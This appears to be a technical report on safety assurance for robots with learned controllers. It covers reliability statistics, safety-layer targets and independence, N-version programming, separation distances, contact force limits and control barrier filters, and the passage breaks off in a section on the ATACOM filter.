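Design reviews and simulation give some confidence in a robot before it is put to work, and Bayesian statistics can combine that confidence with the test record. But a full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate. When the test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the probabilities the analyst assigned without evidence.

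Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states how confident they are that the car meets a demanding design goal, and gives a floor below which no real vehicle's failure rate could fall. Many prior distributions fit those two statements. The method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. For a test without failures, the result is approximately

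confidence = θe^(−εT) / [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)],

where θ is the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the goal ε, p is the rate the assessor wants to demonstrate, and T is the amount of failure-free operation.

With 90% prior confidence that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure, were enough for 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as humans. With 10% prior confidence, it took 476 million miles. For the workshop robot, the same formula reduces the 12 million hours to 3 million with 90% prior confidence that the robot is 100 times better than the target, and increases them to 21 million with 10%.

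Three million hours is still about 750 robot-years, and the 90% prior confidence needs a justification. Zhao and colleagues would base it largely on simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods, and on how similar systems performed after similar checks. Most of the confidence would therefore come from the safety layer. That is legitimate for estimating how often the complete robot hurts someone. But confidence in the safety layer doesn't help estimate the demand rate, which depends on what the learned controller does before the layer intervenes.

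The method also shows how much more driving a model update requires. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death to support the same claim. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. An assessor could not easily justify 99% confidence for a retrained network, because there is no list of what has changed in its behaviour.

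The log also needs to show whether each error was a missed hazard or a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad apply the method to a monitor with and without such a log. With the log and one plausible set of prior beliefs, a single failure reduces the most sceptical assessor's confidence to zero, and no finite run of correct decisions can restore it. If the log doesn't separate the two types of error, the same assessor would calculate that a finite number of correct decisions is enough, and might accept the monitor too soon. They show that stating a minimum probability for each type of error prevents confidence from falling to zero, but this requires evidence about each type.

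### A target that does not depend on the demand rate

The company can set a target for the safety layer without knowing the demand rate. Suppose the layer breaks and nobody notices. The next unsafe approach injures someone, after which the company takes the robot out of service and repairs the layer. However often unsafe approaches occur, each breakdown leads to at most one accident, so these accidents cannot be more frequent than breakdowns:

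hazard rate ≤ PFH.

Lundteigen and Rausand give this rule for high-demand functions, alongside the product of demand rate and PFD for low-demand ones.

For the workshop robot, the required PFH is 10⁻³ a year divided by 4,000 hours a year, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This falls in the SIL 2 band, whereas the LOPA division led to SIL 4. The required PFH would be the same whether the controller made one unsafe approach a year or one an hour.

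The two results differ because the product of demand rate and PFD counts some accidents that would never happen. A single-channel layer that breaks at a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and is tested once a year has an average PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying by 40 demands a year gives 0.02 accidents a year, although the layer breaks only 0.001 times a year. The product counts every unsafe approach between the breakdown and the next test as a separate accident, but in practice the first accident would reveal the fault.

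Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* gives a formula from an IEC technical report that covers both low and high demand rates:

hazard rate = PFH × (1 − e^(−demand rate × test interval / 2)).

The last column below applies it to the same layer, still with one test a year.

| Unsafe approaches a year | PFD required by the LOPA division | Harmful contacts a year at a PFH of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
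|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 × 10⁻³ (SIL 2) | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) | 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 40 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ (SIL 4) | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 400 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ (stricter than SIL 4) | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

The protective stop on an industrial robot has a default level of SIL 2, so ordinary hardware is in the right range. But the company has to specify a maximum rate of dangerous failures, not just the SIL, because the SIL 2 band extends to 10⁻⁶ per hour, which would allow up to four harmful contacts in 1,000 years instead of one. Even the robot standard's limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for Class II robots without redundant channels would allow 1.8.

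Lundteigen and colleagues work through the choice between PFD and PFH for their waste-gas vessel. If the safety function fails to open the outlet, a mechanical device should open at a slightly higher pressure. Their figures imply that this device fails on one demand in 100. The plant tolerates 10⁻⁴ accidents a year, so the safety function may fail to respond 0.01 times a year. At two demands a year, it needs a PFD of 0.005, which is SIL 2. At 20 a year, a rate they include only for illustration, it needs 0.0005, which is SIL 3. This shortens the interval between tests from 2,439 hours to 244. If the plant tolerated only 10⁻⁵ accidents a year, 20 demands a year would require a test almost every day. Lundteigen and colleagues consider such frequent testing unrealistic and expect it to wear out the equipment.

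In terms of PFH, 0.01 failures a year is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at any demand rate, which is only SIL 1. The vessel's hardware, at 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, would still miss this target, because the PFH of a single channel includes no credit for tests. Using PFH for the robot therefore means the company doesn't need the demand rate, but it doesn't make the target easier to meet.

*Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* (Hokstad, 2014) argues for the opposite choice: using the average PFD or the hazard rate at both low and high demand, with each demand also counting as a test. PFH would then be most relevant to continuous operation. This approach is more precise where the demand rate is known, as it is for the vessel, but it would again require a demand rate for the robot, which is unknown.

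### Conditions on the PFH bound

The bound assumes that the robot stops operating once someone discovers that the layer has failed. In *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues simulated a two-channel safety system to see how much this assumption matters. When operators shut the equipment down after both channels had failed, the accident rate levelled off at high demand rates. When the equipment kept running during repairs, the accident rate continued to rise with the demand rate.

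They also found that the standard formulas can underestimate PFH at intermediate demand rates. Very frequent demands reveal a fault in one channel quickly, but with fewer demands the fault can stay hidden long enough for the second channel to fail too. An assessor who relies on the PFH of a two-channel stop should therefore check how soon the calculation assumes the first fault will be found.

The workshop robot should stop as soon as its safety layer detects a dangerous fault in itself, because a demand may arrive before the repair is complete. If a repair takes 24 hours and demands come once a week, the chance of this is about 14%, according to Rausand and Lundteigen in *Calculation of PFH*.

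Multiplying PFH by the share of time that a person is present underestimates the hazard rate, because a layer that breaks while the room is empty can still be broken when someone walks in months later. Suppose a second workshop where people come within reach a hundredth as often, so that there are 0.4 unsafe approaches a year instead of 40. An assessor who took the hazard rate to be 1% of PFH might allow a PFH 100 times higher, at 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too weak even for SIL 1. With yearly tests, the hazard rate is 18% of PFH, so the assessor can raise the permitted PFH by a factor of only about 5.5. Raising it by a factor of 100 would lead to about 18 times as many harmful contacts as the company tolerates. More frequent tests would justify a larger factor, but calculating that factor also requires the demand rate.

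PFH figures also come mainly from hardware failure rates. For software in the safety layer, IEC 61508 recommends stricter development practices at higher SILs. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of the standard still did not agree on how dependable a system is when it is developed using the practices for its SIL.

The largest gap is that PFH covers only failures to do what the designers specified. Demands that meet no trip condition, like the knife, cause accidents at a rate of

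demand rate × (1 − coverage).

If the trip conditions detected 99% of the 40 unsafe approaches in time, the other 1% would cause 0.4 harmful contacts a year, which is 400 times the tolerable frequency. The PFH target for the hardware doesn't depend on the demand rate, but the estimate of how often people get hurt still does.

### How further training can reduce coverage

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found in tests on a simulated car that a safety layer's coverage can change as the controller improves. Knowing that an improved controller makes fewer unsafe approaches is therefore not enough to conclude that there will be fewer accidents.

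Terrosi and colleagues studied a car driven by a neural network, with a separate monitor that used a laser scanner and no machine learning to track obstacles and brake before a collision. They saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. Most runs continued until the car crashed. They then replayed each recorded run with the same monitor able to brake in the last two seconds before the crash. Coverage was the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

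| Training stage and traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage, normal traffic | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Fifth stage, normal traffic | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Second stage, twice as many vehicles | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Fifth stage, twice as many vehicles | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Between the second and fifth stages, the network became safer when driving without the monitor, but the car with the monitor became slightly more dangerous in normal traffic and 18% more dangerous with twice as many vehicles. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, and the monitor could prevent a smaller share of those that remained. An engineer who combined the second stage's coverage with the fifth stage's crash rate would have underestimated the accident rate by an average of 39% across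 four levels of difficulty.

The experiment shows that the effect can occur but doesn't establish whether it is common. The simulated car was far less safe than any real product, and Terrosi and colleagues do not expect the numbers to apply to real products. The monitor helped at every stage, and with the monitor, the fifth version still crashed less often than the first. The simulation left out accidents that the monitor might cause, such as rear-end collisions caused by hard braking.

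This effect may be weaker for a workshop robot with simple trip conditions. A scanner that stops any moving arm when a person comes within a fixed distance does not have to predict a collision, so its effectiveness depends less on what the controller has learned. But it protects only against dangers that can be detected by measuring distance. If training removes the clumsy reaches that the scanner would have stopped but leaves the blade-first handovers it would miss, coverage will fall even though the safety layer has not changed. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to assess the controller and monitor together after every change to the network, which is much more work than assessing each separately.

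## Keeping the safety layer independent of the learned controller

Multiplying a demand rate by a PFD, or one layer's PFD by another's, is valid only if the failures involved are independent. Suppose each of two layers fails on one demand in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, both fail on one demand in a million. But if one in twenty of those failures comes from a cause that disables both layers, such as a fault in a shared power supply, they fail together on at least one demand in 20,000, at least 50 times as often.

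### Tracing what the two sides share

An assessor tests independence by tracing the controller and the safety layer from sensor to motor and marking everything they share. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, describes how Britain's regulator, HSE, applies the test to process plants. The company must have documents proving that a layer is independent and can prevent the accident on its own. HSE gives no credit for an operator who relies on the control system's sensor or acts through another layer's valve.

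Bridges and colleagues count two functions of one control system as separate layers only if they have separate sensors, input cards, processors, output cards and valves. The two may share only the backplane, the board that the cards plug into. Similarly, an analyst may count a work group, such as one operating shift, only once per accident scenario. Bridges and colleagues also account for human errors that disable a whole layer, such as miscalibrating several sensors. SIL calculations under the standards omit these errors, and including them can lower a function from SIL 3 to SIL 1.

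For a robot with a learned controller, the trace covers seven items:

- Sensors: dirt on a shared lens can hide a person from both sides.
- Computing: if both programs run on one processor, a single fault can stop both.
- Power: one voltage spike can damage both computers.
- Software: a shared operating system or camera driver brings its errors to both.
- Actuators: the safety layer needs its own way to stop the arm, because a faulty motor drive may ignore a request to slow down.
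- Training data: two networks that learned from the same recordings may fail to recognise the same things.
- Maintenance staff: one technician can load a wrong setting into both.

Training data has no counterpart in a conventional plant, so the usual checklists omit it.

Some shared items are harmless. If the workshop robot's motors and safety layer run from one battery, a flat battery makes the brakes spring shut, which stops the arm. The assessor therefore has to check, for each shared item, whether any failure could leave the arm moving without protection.

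### A simple checker that can override a complex controller

Computer scientists have a standard design for using a component that nobody can verify. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with sorting a list. One program is slow but proven correct, and another is fast but unproven. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct whatever the fast program does.

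The Simplex architecture checks whether the robot, after carrying out a command, would still be in a state that a simple backup controller can handle. This is easier than checking whether the motion is right, for which there is no simple test. If the robot might not be in such a state, the decision module rejects the command and the backup takes over. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the sophisticated controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable.

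On the workshop robot, the backup controller only stops the arm, and the decision module compares the scanner's distance reading with a limit. The limit must leave the arm enough room to stop. Mehmood et al. (2021) adapt the architecture to work with backup controllers that nobody has verified in advance. Their version checks a whole sequence of backup commands while the system runs. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) lists a supervision function that keeps a system within safe limits among its measures for using AI in safety-related equipment.

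The guarantee depends on the override working regardless of the state of the complex side. Sha lists three properties that engineers need to verify: faults in the complex components cannot corrupt the simple one, the simple one runs in time, and it works correctly despite every fault the designers assumed possible. A checker that runs as one more program on the main computer is unlikely to have the first property. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) point out in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* that even a formally verified checker of this kind is exposed to errors in the operating system and the microprocessor. Sha and collaborators put the safety part on a separate programmable chip with no operating system. After the Stuxnet worm showed that attackers could reach industrial controllers, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) used trusted,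 separate hardware in *S3A* to oversee a control platform that might be compromised.

Kim and colleagues require every command to pass through the safety layer before it reaches the actuators. On a robot arm, wiring can enforce this if the safety controller operates the brakes and the switches that feed the motors. The main computer then has no connection that could override them, and no permission to change the safety settings. The safety controller must also stop the arm if it loses the scanner's signal, or a cut cable would disable the protection.

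Designers can also build in a bypass by accident. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that the computer responsible for moving the fuel could no longer send commands, but was still rated the healthier of the two fuel computers. A separate device monitored the fuel level and generated a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer disregarded such warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms. A robot would have a similar flaw if it ignored the scanner whenever the learned controller reported that it had detected the person.

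### Why separately written programs fail together

Two programs can contain the same mistake even if they run on separate hardware. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program without contact, and a vote among the programs' outputs is meant to override an error in any one of them. The expected gain depends on the assumption that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

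Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

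One program from California failed on 97 inputs. A program from Virginia failed on 94 of the same inputs, although it failed on only 0.23% of inputs overall. The programmers had made some of the same reasoning errors. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

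The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson do not claim that the result extends to other problems. They also do not conclude that extra versions are useless. Littlewood and Rushby read the experiment as showing that the average benefit of extra versions can be considerable, but the experiment doesn't help calculate the benefit for a particular pair of programs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with multiple versions again because language models have made programs cheap to write. Versions written by one model could well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

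Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why independent work is not enough. Let θ(x) be the share of all independently written programs that would fail on input x. If two programs are picked at random, the probability that both fail on a random input is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the product that independence would give. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

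Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect with a hypothetical set of inputs. Programs fail on an average of two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. Two programs would then fail together on about six inputs in a million, nearly 150 times as many as if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs would reduce failures by a factor of about 100, instead of more than 100,000 with independent failures.

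The effect matters particularly for a safety layer, because the layer has to act when the controller makes a mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of situations are hard, perhaps because a person is half hidden in poor light. The controller and a camera-based checker each miss the person in 10% of hard situations and 0.1% of the others. In tests on random situations, the checker fails 0.2% of the time, which is in the SIL 2 band. But about half of the controller's misses come from the hard 1%, so when the controller has missed the person, the checker also fails about 5% of the time, which is only in the SIL 1 band. This happens even if the two err independently within the hard situations and within the others.

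### A checker that may be perfect

A checker with no design faults would not have this problem. Littlewood and Rushby's work on such checkers grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station's main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. A second, hard-wired system could also shut down the reactor, and it was so much simpler that it might have had no design faults.

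Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple system is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which a design fault would make it fail. Then

probability that both fail on a demand ≤ p_A × p_B.

The complex and simple systems can both fail on the same demand only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect, meaning that it contains a fault. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does. The probability that both fail is then the probability that the complex system fails multiplied by the probability that the simple one is imperfect. Multiplying is valid because a hard demand, which makes the complex system more likely to fail, doesn't affect whether the simple system contains a fault.

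Assessors do not know p_A and p_B exactly, and their opinions of the two may be linked. Someone who watches the complex system fail a test may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby cover this with an extra term C, the probability of a cause that defeats both systems. Their example is

C + p_A × p_B = 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵.

The value of C matches a limit recommended for common-cause failures in British civil nuclear systems. The total cannot fall below C. If p_A and p_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the argument to a "quasi-perfect" system, one that may fail, but too rarely to matter in practice.

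A robot's controller runs continuously, so the bound becomes a rate:

accident rate ≤ M + F × p_B,

where F is the rate of unsafe approaches and M is the rate of accidents caused by mechanisms that both sides share. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple design that engineers have verified thoroughly. With 40 unsafe approaches a year, no shared mechanisms and a p_B of 10⁻³, the bound is 0.04 harmful contacts a year, or 40 times what the company in the example tolerates.

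Like the LOPA division, this bound includes accidents that would never happen. It represents a 1 in 1,000 chance that the checker is faulty and misses all 40 approaches every year. If the company withdraws the checker after the first accident, the expected number of accidents from its design faults is at most 0.001 over the robot's whole life. Hardware failures add to this number. A single failure in the final tests would also defeat the claim, because it would prove that the checker is imperfect, and the company would then have to replace it.

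A checker can be perfect only with respect to the properties its designers specified. On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, a monitor checked whether one of the aircraft's data connections was delivering plausible values. It was set to treat a roll faster than 40 degrees per second as impossible, but the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor registered a fault and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby stress that the monitor did not fail, because the error was in the property it had to check.

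How well such a property tracks the real danger varies from one demand to the next, so an assessor has to estimate it as a reliability and cannot include it in p_B. For the robot, this is a matter of coverage, because a perfect distance checker will still permit the blade-first handover. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the monitored properties from the safety argument for the whole system rather than from the software requirements of the complex side, which may themselves be wrong. On the A340, monitoring how the fuel was distributed among the tanks would have revealed the problem much earlier. The robot's checker should likewise measure the distance to the person, not whether the arm is following the controller's planned path.

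### The test applied to three robot designs

The table applies the test to three possible safety layers for the workshop robot. Each has its own computer and its own means of stopping the arm.

| Item | Laser scanner with safety-rated controller | Person detector using the controller's camera | Vision-language model judging the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Separate | Shared | Shared, if it judges the same images |
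| Computing | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Power | Shared, but loss of power stops the arm | Same | Same |
| Software | Separate | Shared camera driver | Shared camera driver, possibly the same pretrained network |
| Actuators | Separate brakes and power switches | Same | Same |
| Training data | None in the safety layer | May overlap | Probably overlaps |
| Maintenance staff | Shared unless the company separates the roles | Same | Same |

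The laser scanner is a good choice for the safety layer because its logic is simple enough to support a claim of possible perfection and does not depend on anything the network has learned. The company still has to decide who may change the scanner's settings. It should also check whether the learned controller uses the scanner's data to steer the base. If it does, and the scanner misses a person, the controller can drive the robot toward that person without the safety layer stopping it.

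The person detector fails the test because it uses the same camera as the controller. Suppose four of the 40 unsafe approaches a year happen because glare or a dirty lens hid the person. The detector will miss those four however good its software is, so M alone is four harmful contacts a year. HSE's rule for process plants would exclude this design because it denies credit to any layer that relies on the control system's sensor.

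A second computer doesn't protect against failures that both computers share. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes camera-based person detection running on two matching boards, so that one can keep protecting people while the other restarts. The design targets PL d, assuming that only one fault occurs at a time. This deals with a crashed board, but if both boards run the same detection network, they will both miss a person it doesn't recognise. A second camera at another angle would help if one lens were dirty, but both cameras would still depend on the lighting. Nuclear plants go further and base their protection channels on different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow.

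A vision-language model is an attractive choice for judging the controller because it might recognise dangers that a scanner can't. Kim and colleagues argue for external monitors in a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They argue that safety training inside the controller leaves nothing to block an action when the controller responds wrongly to a new hazard. They also argue that a single learned guardrail for every kind of danger would be weak, because real training data contain few catastrophic failures. They propose one gate that screens plans for dangerous meaning and another that enforces physical limits on the commands.

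Kim and colleagues say the monitor should share no parameters, training objectives or optimisation procedure with the model it monitors, and as little training data as possible. It should examine explicit plans and commands instead of the controller's internal representations. But they concede that independence may be hard to ensure when the monitor is a foundation model. Models from different companies can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, so their errors may be correlated. They call for ways to measure this dependence but do not say how large it is. A foundation-model monitor may also be slow, in which case the physical gate has to restrict the robot until the monitor answers.

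Littlewood and Rushby's bound doesn't help here, because nobody can plausibly claim that a large vision-language model is perfect. With p_B equal to 1, the bound is just the controller's own rate of unsafe approaches. The company can't use the ordinary LOPA multiplication either, because it requires independence. An assessor might still allow some credit, up to the factor of ten for equipment without a SIL, if the company can show how often the judge misses this particular controller's mistakes.

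The company could measure that by replaying recordings of the controller's unsafe approaches to the judge. Unlike a general benchmark, this test would capture any correlation between the two models. At 95% confidence, about 30 detections without a miss would support a failure probability of at most 10%, and about 300 would support 1%. If an unsafe approach happens once every 100 hours, collecting 300 takes 30,000 hours, or seven and a half years for one robot, and the company would have to start again after updating either model. The recordings would also leave out any danger that nobody noticed.

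## Writing trip conditions for motion, distance and force

The laser scanner measures how far away a person is, and the safety controller compares that distance with a limit. ISO 10218-2 gives a formula for this limit. The formula comes from a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 moved it into a binding annex. The case for a safety layer is strongest for limits on distance, speed or force, because an engineer can calculate them and then test whether the robot stays within them, whatever the learned controller commands.

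### The distance at which the arm must start to stop

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which the arm can still come to rest before an approaching person reaches it. It adds up how far the person and the arm travel in that time, plus margins for error:

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z.

The person walks towards the arm at speed v_h during both the reaction time T_r and the stopping time T_s. The arm moves towards the person at speed v_r until the brakes act, and then covers the braking distance B. The intrusion distance C is how far a hand or foot can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm.

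If nothing measures the person's speed, designers assume 1.6 m/s. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) uses 2.0 m/s for gaps below half a metre. For light-beam sensors, it uses C = 8(d − 14), where d is the size of the smallest object the sensor can detect and both C and d are in millimetres. If the smallest detectable object is 30 mm, C is 128 mm.

Suppose the workshop robot's arm moves at 1 m/s, the safety layer reacts in 0.1 s and the arm stops in another 0.3 s.

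| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s | 0.64 m |
| Arm before braking | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Arm while braking | 1 m/s falling evenly to zero in 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
| Margins C and Z | 0.128 m for intrusion, the rest for position errors | 0.20 m |
| Total | | 1.09 m |

The person covers more than half of this distance. Slowing the arm to 0.5 m/s reduces the total to 0.69 m, mostly because the arm then stops sooner, which gives the person less time to walk.

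An engineer can also solve the formula for the highest speed the arm may have at the measured distance, as *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) does. With the figures above, the arm may move at 0.65 m/s when the person is 0.8 m away and must be stationary at 0.36 m. Slowing down gradually loses less working time than stopping fully at 1.09 m, but the safety layer must monitor speed as well as distance.

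The stopping time and stopping distance used to calculate a separation distance have to describe the same stop. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of short-range sensors, calculates a separation distance of 0.236 m for a UR10e arm moving at 5 m/s, before allowing for intrusion and errors in the person's position. It assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 s and 50 mm, but an arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 s travels 250 mm. Correcting this raises the separation distance to 0.44 m. The assumed reaction time of 4 ms covers only two cycles of the robot's control loop and leaves no time for sensing.

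Sensor delay matters a great deal when a neural network has to find the person. Bricher and Müller tested four networks with a depth camera and a KUKA arm. The longest delays they measured, from the camera image to the arm reaching its reduced speed, ranged from 0.305 to 0.812 s, during which a person walks 0.49 to 1.30 m. The slowest network was also the most accurate, with a depth error of about 15 cm, compared with 40 cm for a network that only draws a box around the whole body. In some poses, one network did not detect the person at all, a failure that no margin in the formula covers.

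The camera system still finished a screwdriving task in 22.8 s, compared with 27.0 s for a laser scanner, because it could identify the nearest body part and slow the arm less. Bricher and Müller tested one person on one task and present the work as a feasibility study, not a certifiable safety system.

The worked case assumes that the robot's base is parked. If the base is moving, its speed adds to the arm's, and its braking distance counts too. Hartmann and colleagues list mobile platforms among the applications that ISO 10218-1 excludes, so the assessor may have to obtain the base's stopping figures separately.

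### Force and pressure limits for permitted contact

If the task requires people to work within the arm's reach, the designer can permit contact and limit its effect. The 2025 standard lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the annex with these limits is formally only informative, but the main text refers designers to it and requires them to measure contact forces and pressures. The standard also requires a specific assessment of contact with the face and head.

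Each body region has separate limits for impacts and for clamping. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that the limits mark the onset of pain, not injury, and that the specification bans sharp shapes from the robot's surface. The paper cites a classification that counts a contact area of 0.5 cm² as sharp. A force of 50 N on that area produces a pressure of 100 N/cm², ten times the pressure it produces on 5 cm². A force limit alone would therefore allow the arm to press a screwdriver tip into someone's hand.

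The pain thresholds are uncertain. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that pain began below the specification's limits but the most people could bear was above them. Very few people who reached that maximum had even minor bruises. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* tested 37 people and found thresholds considerably different from those of earlier studies, which had used other contact conditions. Both studies use the value below which three quarters of the measured thresholds fall. A contact at a limit defined this way hurts most people, although the bruising results suggest that it rarely injures them.

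A force sensor reacts only after contact has begun, so the arm's speed has to be low enough beforehand. A simple model treats the body part as a spring of stiffness k that absorbs the energy of the impact. The highest permitted speed is then

v = F / √(μk),

where F is the force limit for that body part and μ combines the masses on the two sides, with 1/μ = 1/m_arm + 1/m_body. If the moving arm has an effective mass of 5 kg and strikes a 40 kg torso, picking up a 5 kg part lowers the permitted speed by a quarter. A robot that fetches whatever people ask for needs a limit based on its heaviest permitted load, or a reliable measurement of the load.

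Bricher and Müller determined the permitted speeds for their arm and screwdriving tool by pressing the arm against a force gauge at five speeds, ten times each. The arm was set to stop when the external torque on any joint exceeded 20 newton metres. Under the stricter clamping limits, the permitted speeds were 50 mm/s near the head and lower legs, 100 mm/s near the hands, arms and chest, and 200 mm/s near the thighs. All are below the 250 mm/s that the standard allows as a "reduced speed", so a robot can keep to the reduced speed and still exceed the contact limits.

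### Safety filters and the barrier condition

A trip interrupts the task, whereas a safety filter only adjusts the command to keep the robot in its safe set. Engineers usually describe the set with a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the set and zero at its boundary. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language-action models, uses the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safe distance:

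h = d − d_safe.

A control barrier function is an h for which the filter can always find a command that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The condition allows h to shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. For an arm moving at speed u towards a fixed shelf, dh/dt is −u, so the condition becomes

u ≤ α (d − d_safe).

With α = 2 per second and a safe distance of 0.1 m, the arm may approach at up to 1 m/s from 0.6 m away, at up to 0.5 m/s from 0.35 m, and not at all from 0.1 m. If the learned controller commands a lower speed, the filter does not change the command.

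α must be low enough that the arm can brake as fast as the falling speed limit requires. The required deceleration is αu, which is 2 m/s² at 1 m/s with α = 2. The arm in the worked case can manage about 3.3 m/s². With α = 10, the filter would not intervene at that speed until the arm was 0.1 m from the boundary. The arm needs 0.15 m to stop, so it would overshoot by 5 cm.

Action chunks cause a similar problem. If the filter checks only the first command and the arm holds 1 m/s for 0.6 s, the arm travels 0.6 m when only 0.5 m is available. *LIBERO-Safety* therefore applies the condition to the whole chunk. In a test on a real robot, its filter steered the arm around a bottle that the unfiltered arm had knocked over.

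If a person walks towards the arm at speed v_h, the limit becomes u ≤ αh − v_h. As the gap closes, the arm would have to retreat at up to 1.6 m/s, and it would soon reach the end of its travel. The separation formula therefore ensures only that the arm is standing still when the person arrives, and the person can still walk into it.

Reachability analysis works backwards from a collision to find every state from which the worst possible disturbance would cause one, whatever the controller did. The safe set is every other state. An arm moving towards the shelf at 1 m/s with 0.1 m left is already outside the safe set, because it needs 0.15 m to stop. The separation formula is a simple version of this calculation, with a person walking straight at the arm as the worst disturbance.

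The full calculation quickly becomes too large. A table with only ten values for each of an arm's seven joint positions and seven joint speeds would have 10¹⁴ entries. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the result, so the guarantee depends on the network's accuracy. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) compares two ways of using such a network when a robot handles an open bag. One filter didn't change the commands until the network predicted danger, then took over completely. This kept the bag low but hardly let the robot move it along the table. The paper's barrier filter instead corrects the motion gradually.

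### ATACOM on two robot foundation models

ATACOM is a filter that reshapes every command so that the robot can move along the boundary of the safe set but not across it. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, added it to two pretrained models without retraining them for safety. The command that reaches the robot is the sum of three parts:

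safe command = drift compensation + error correction + B(s) × model's command.

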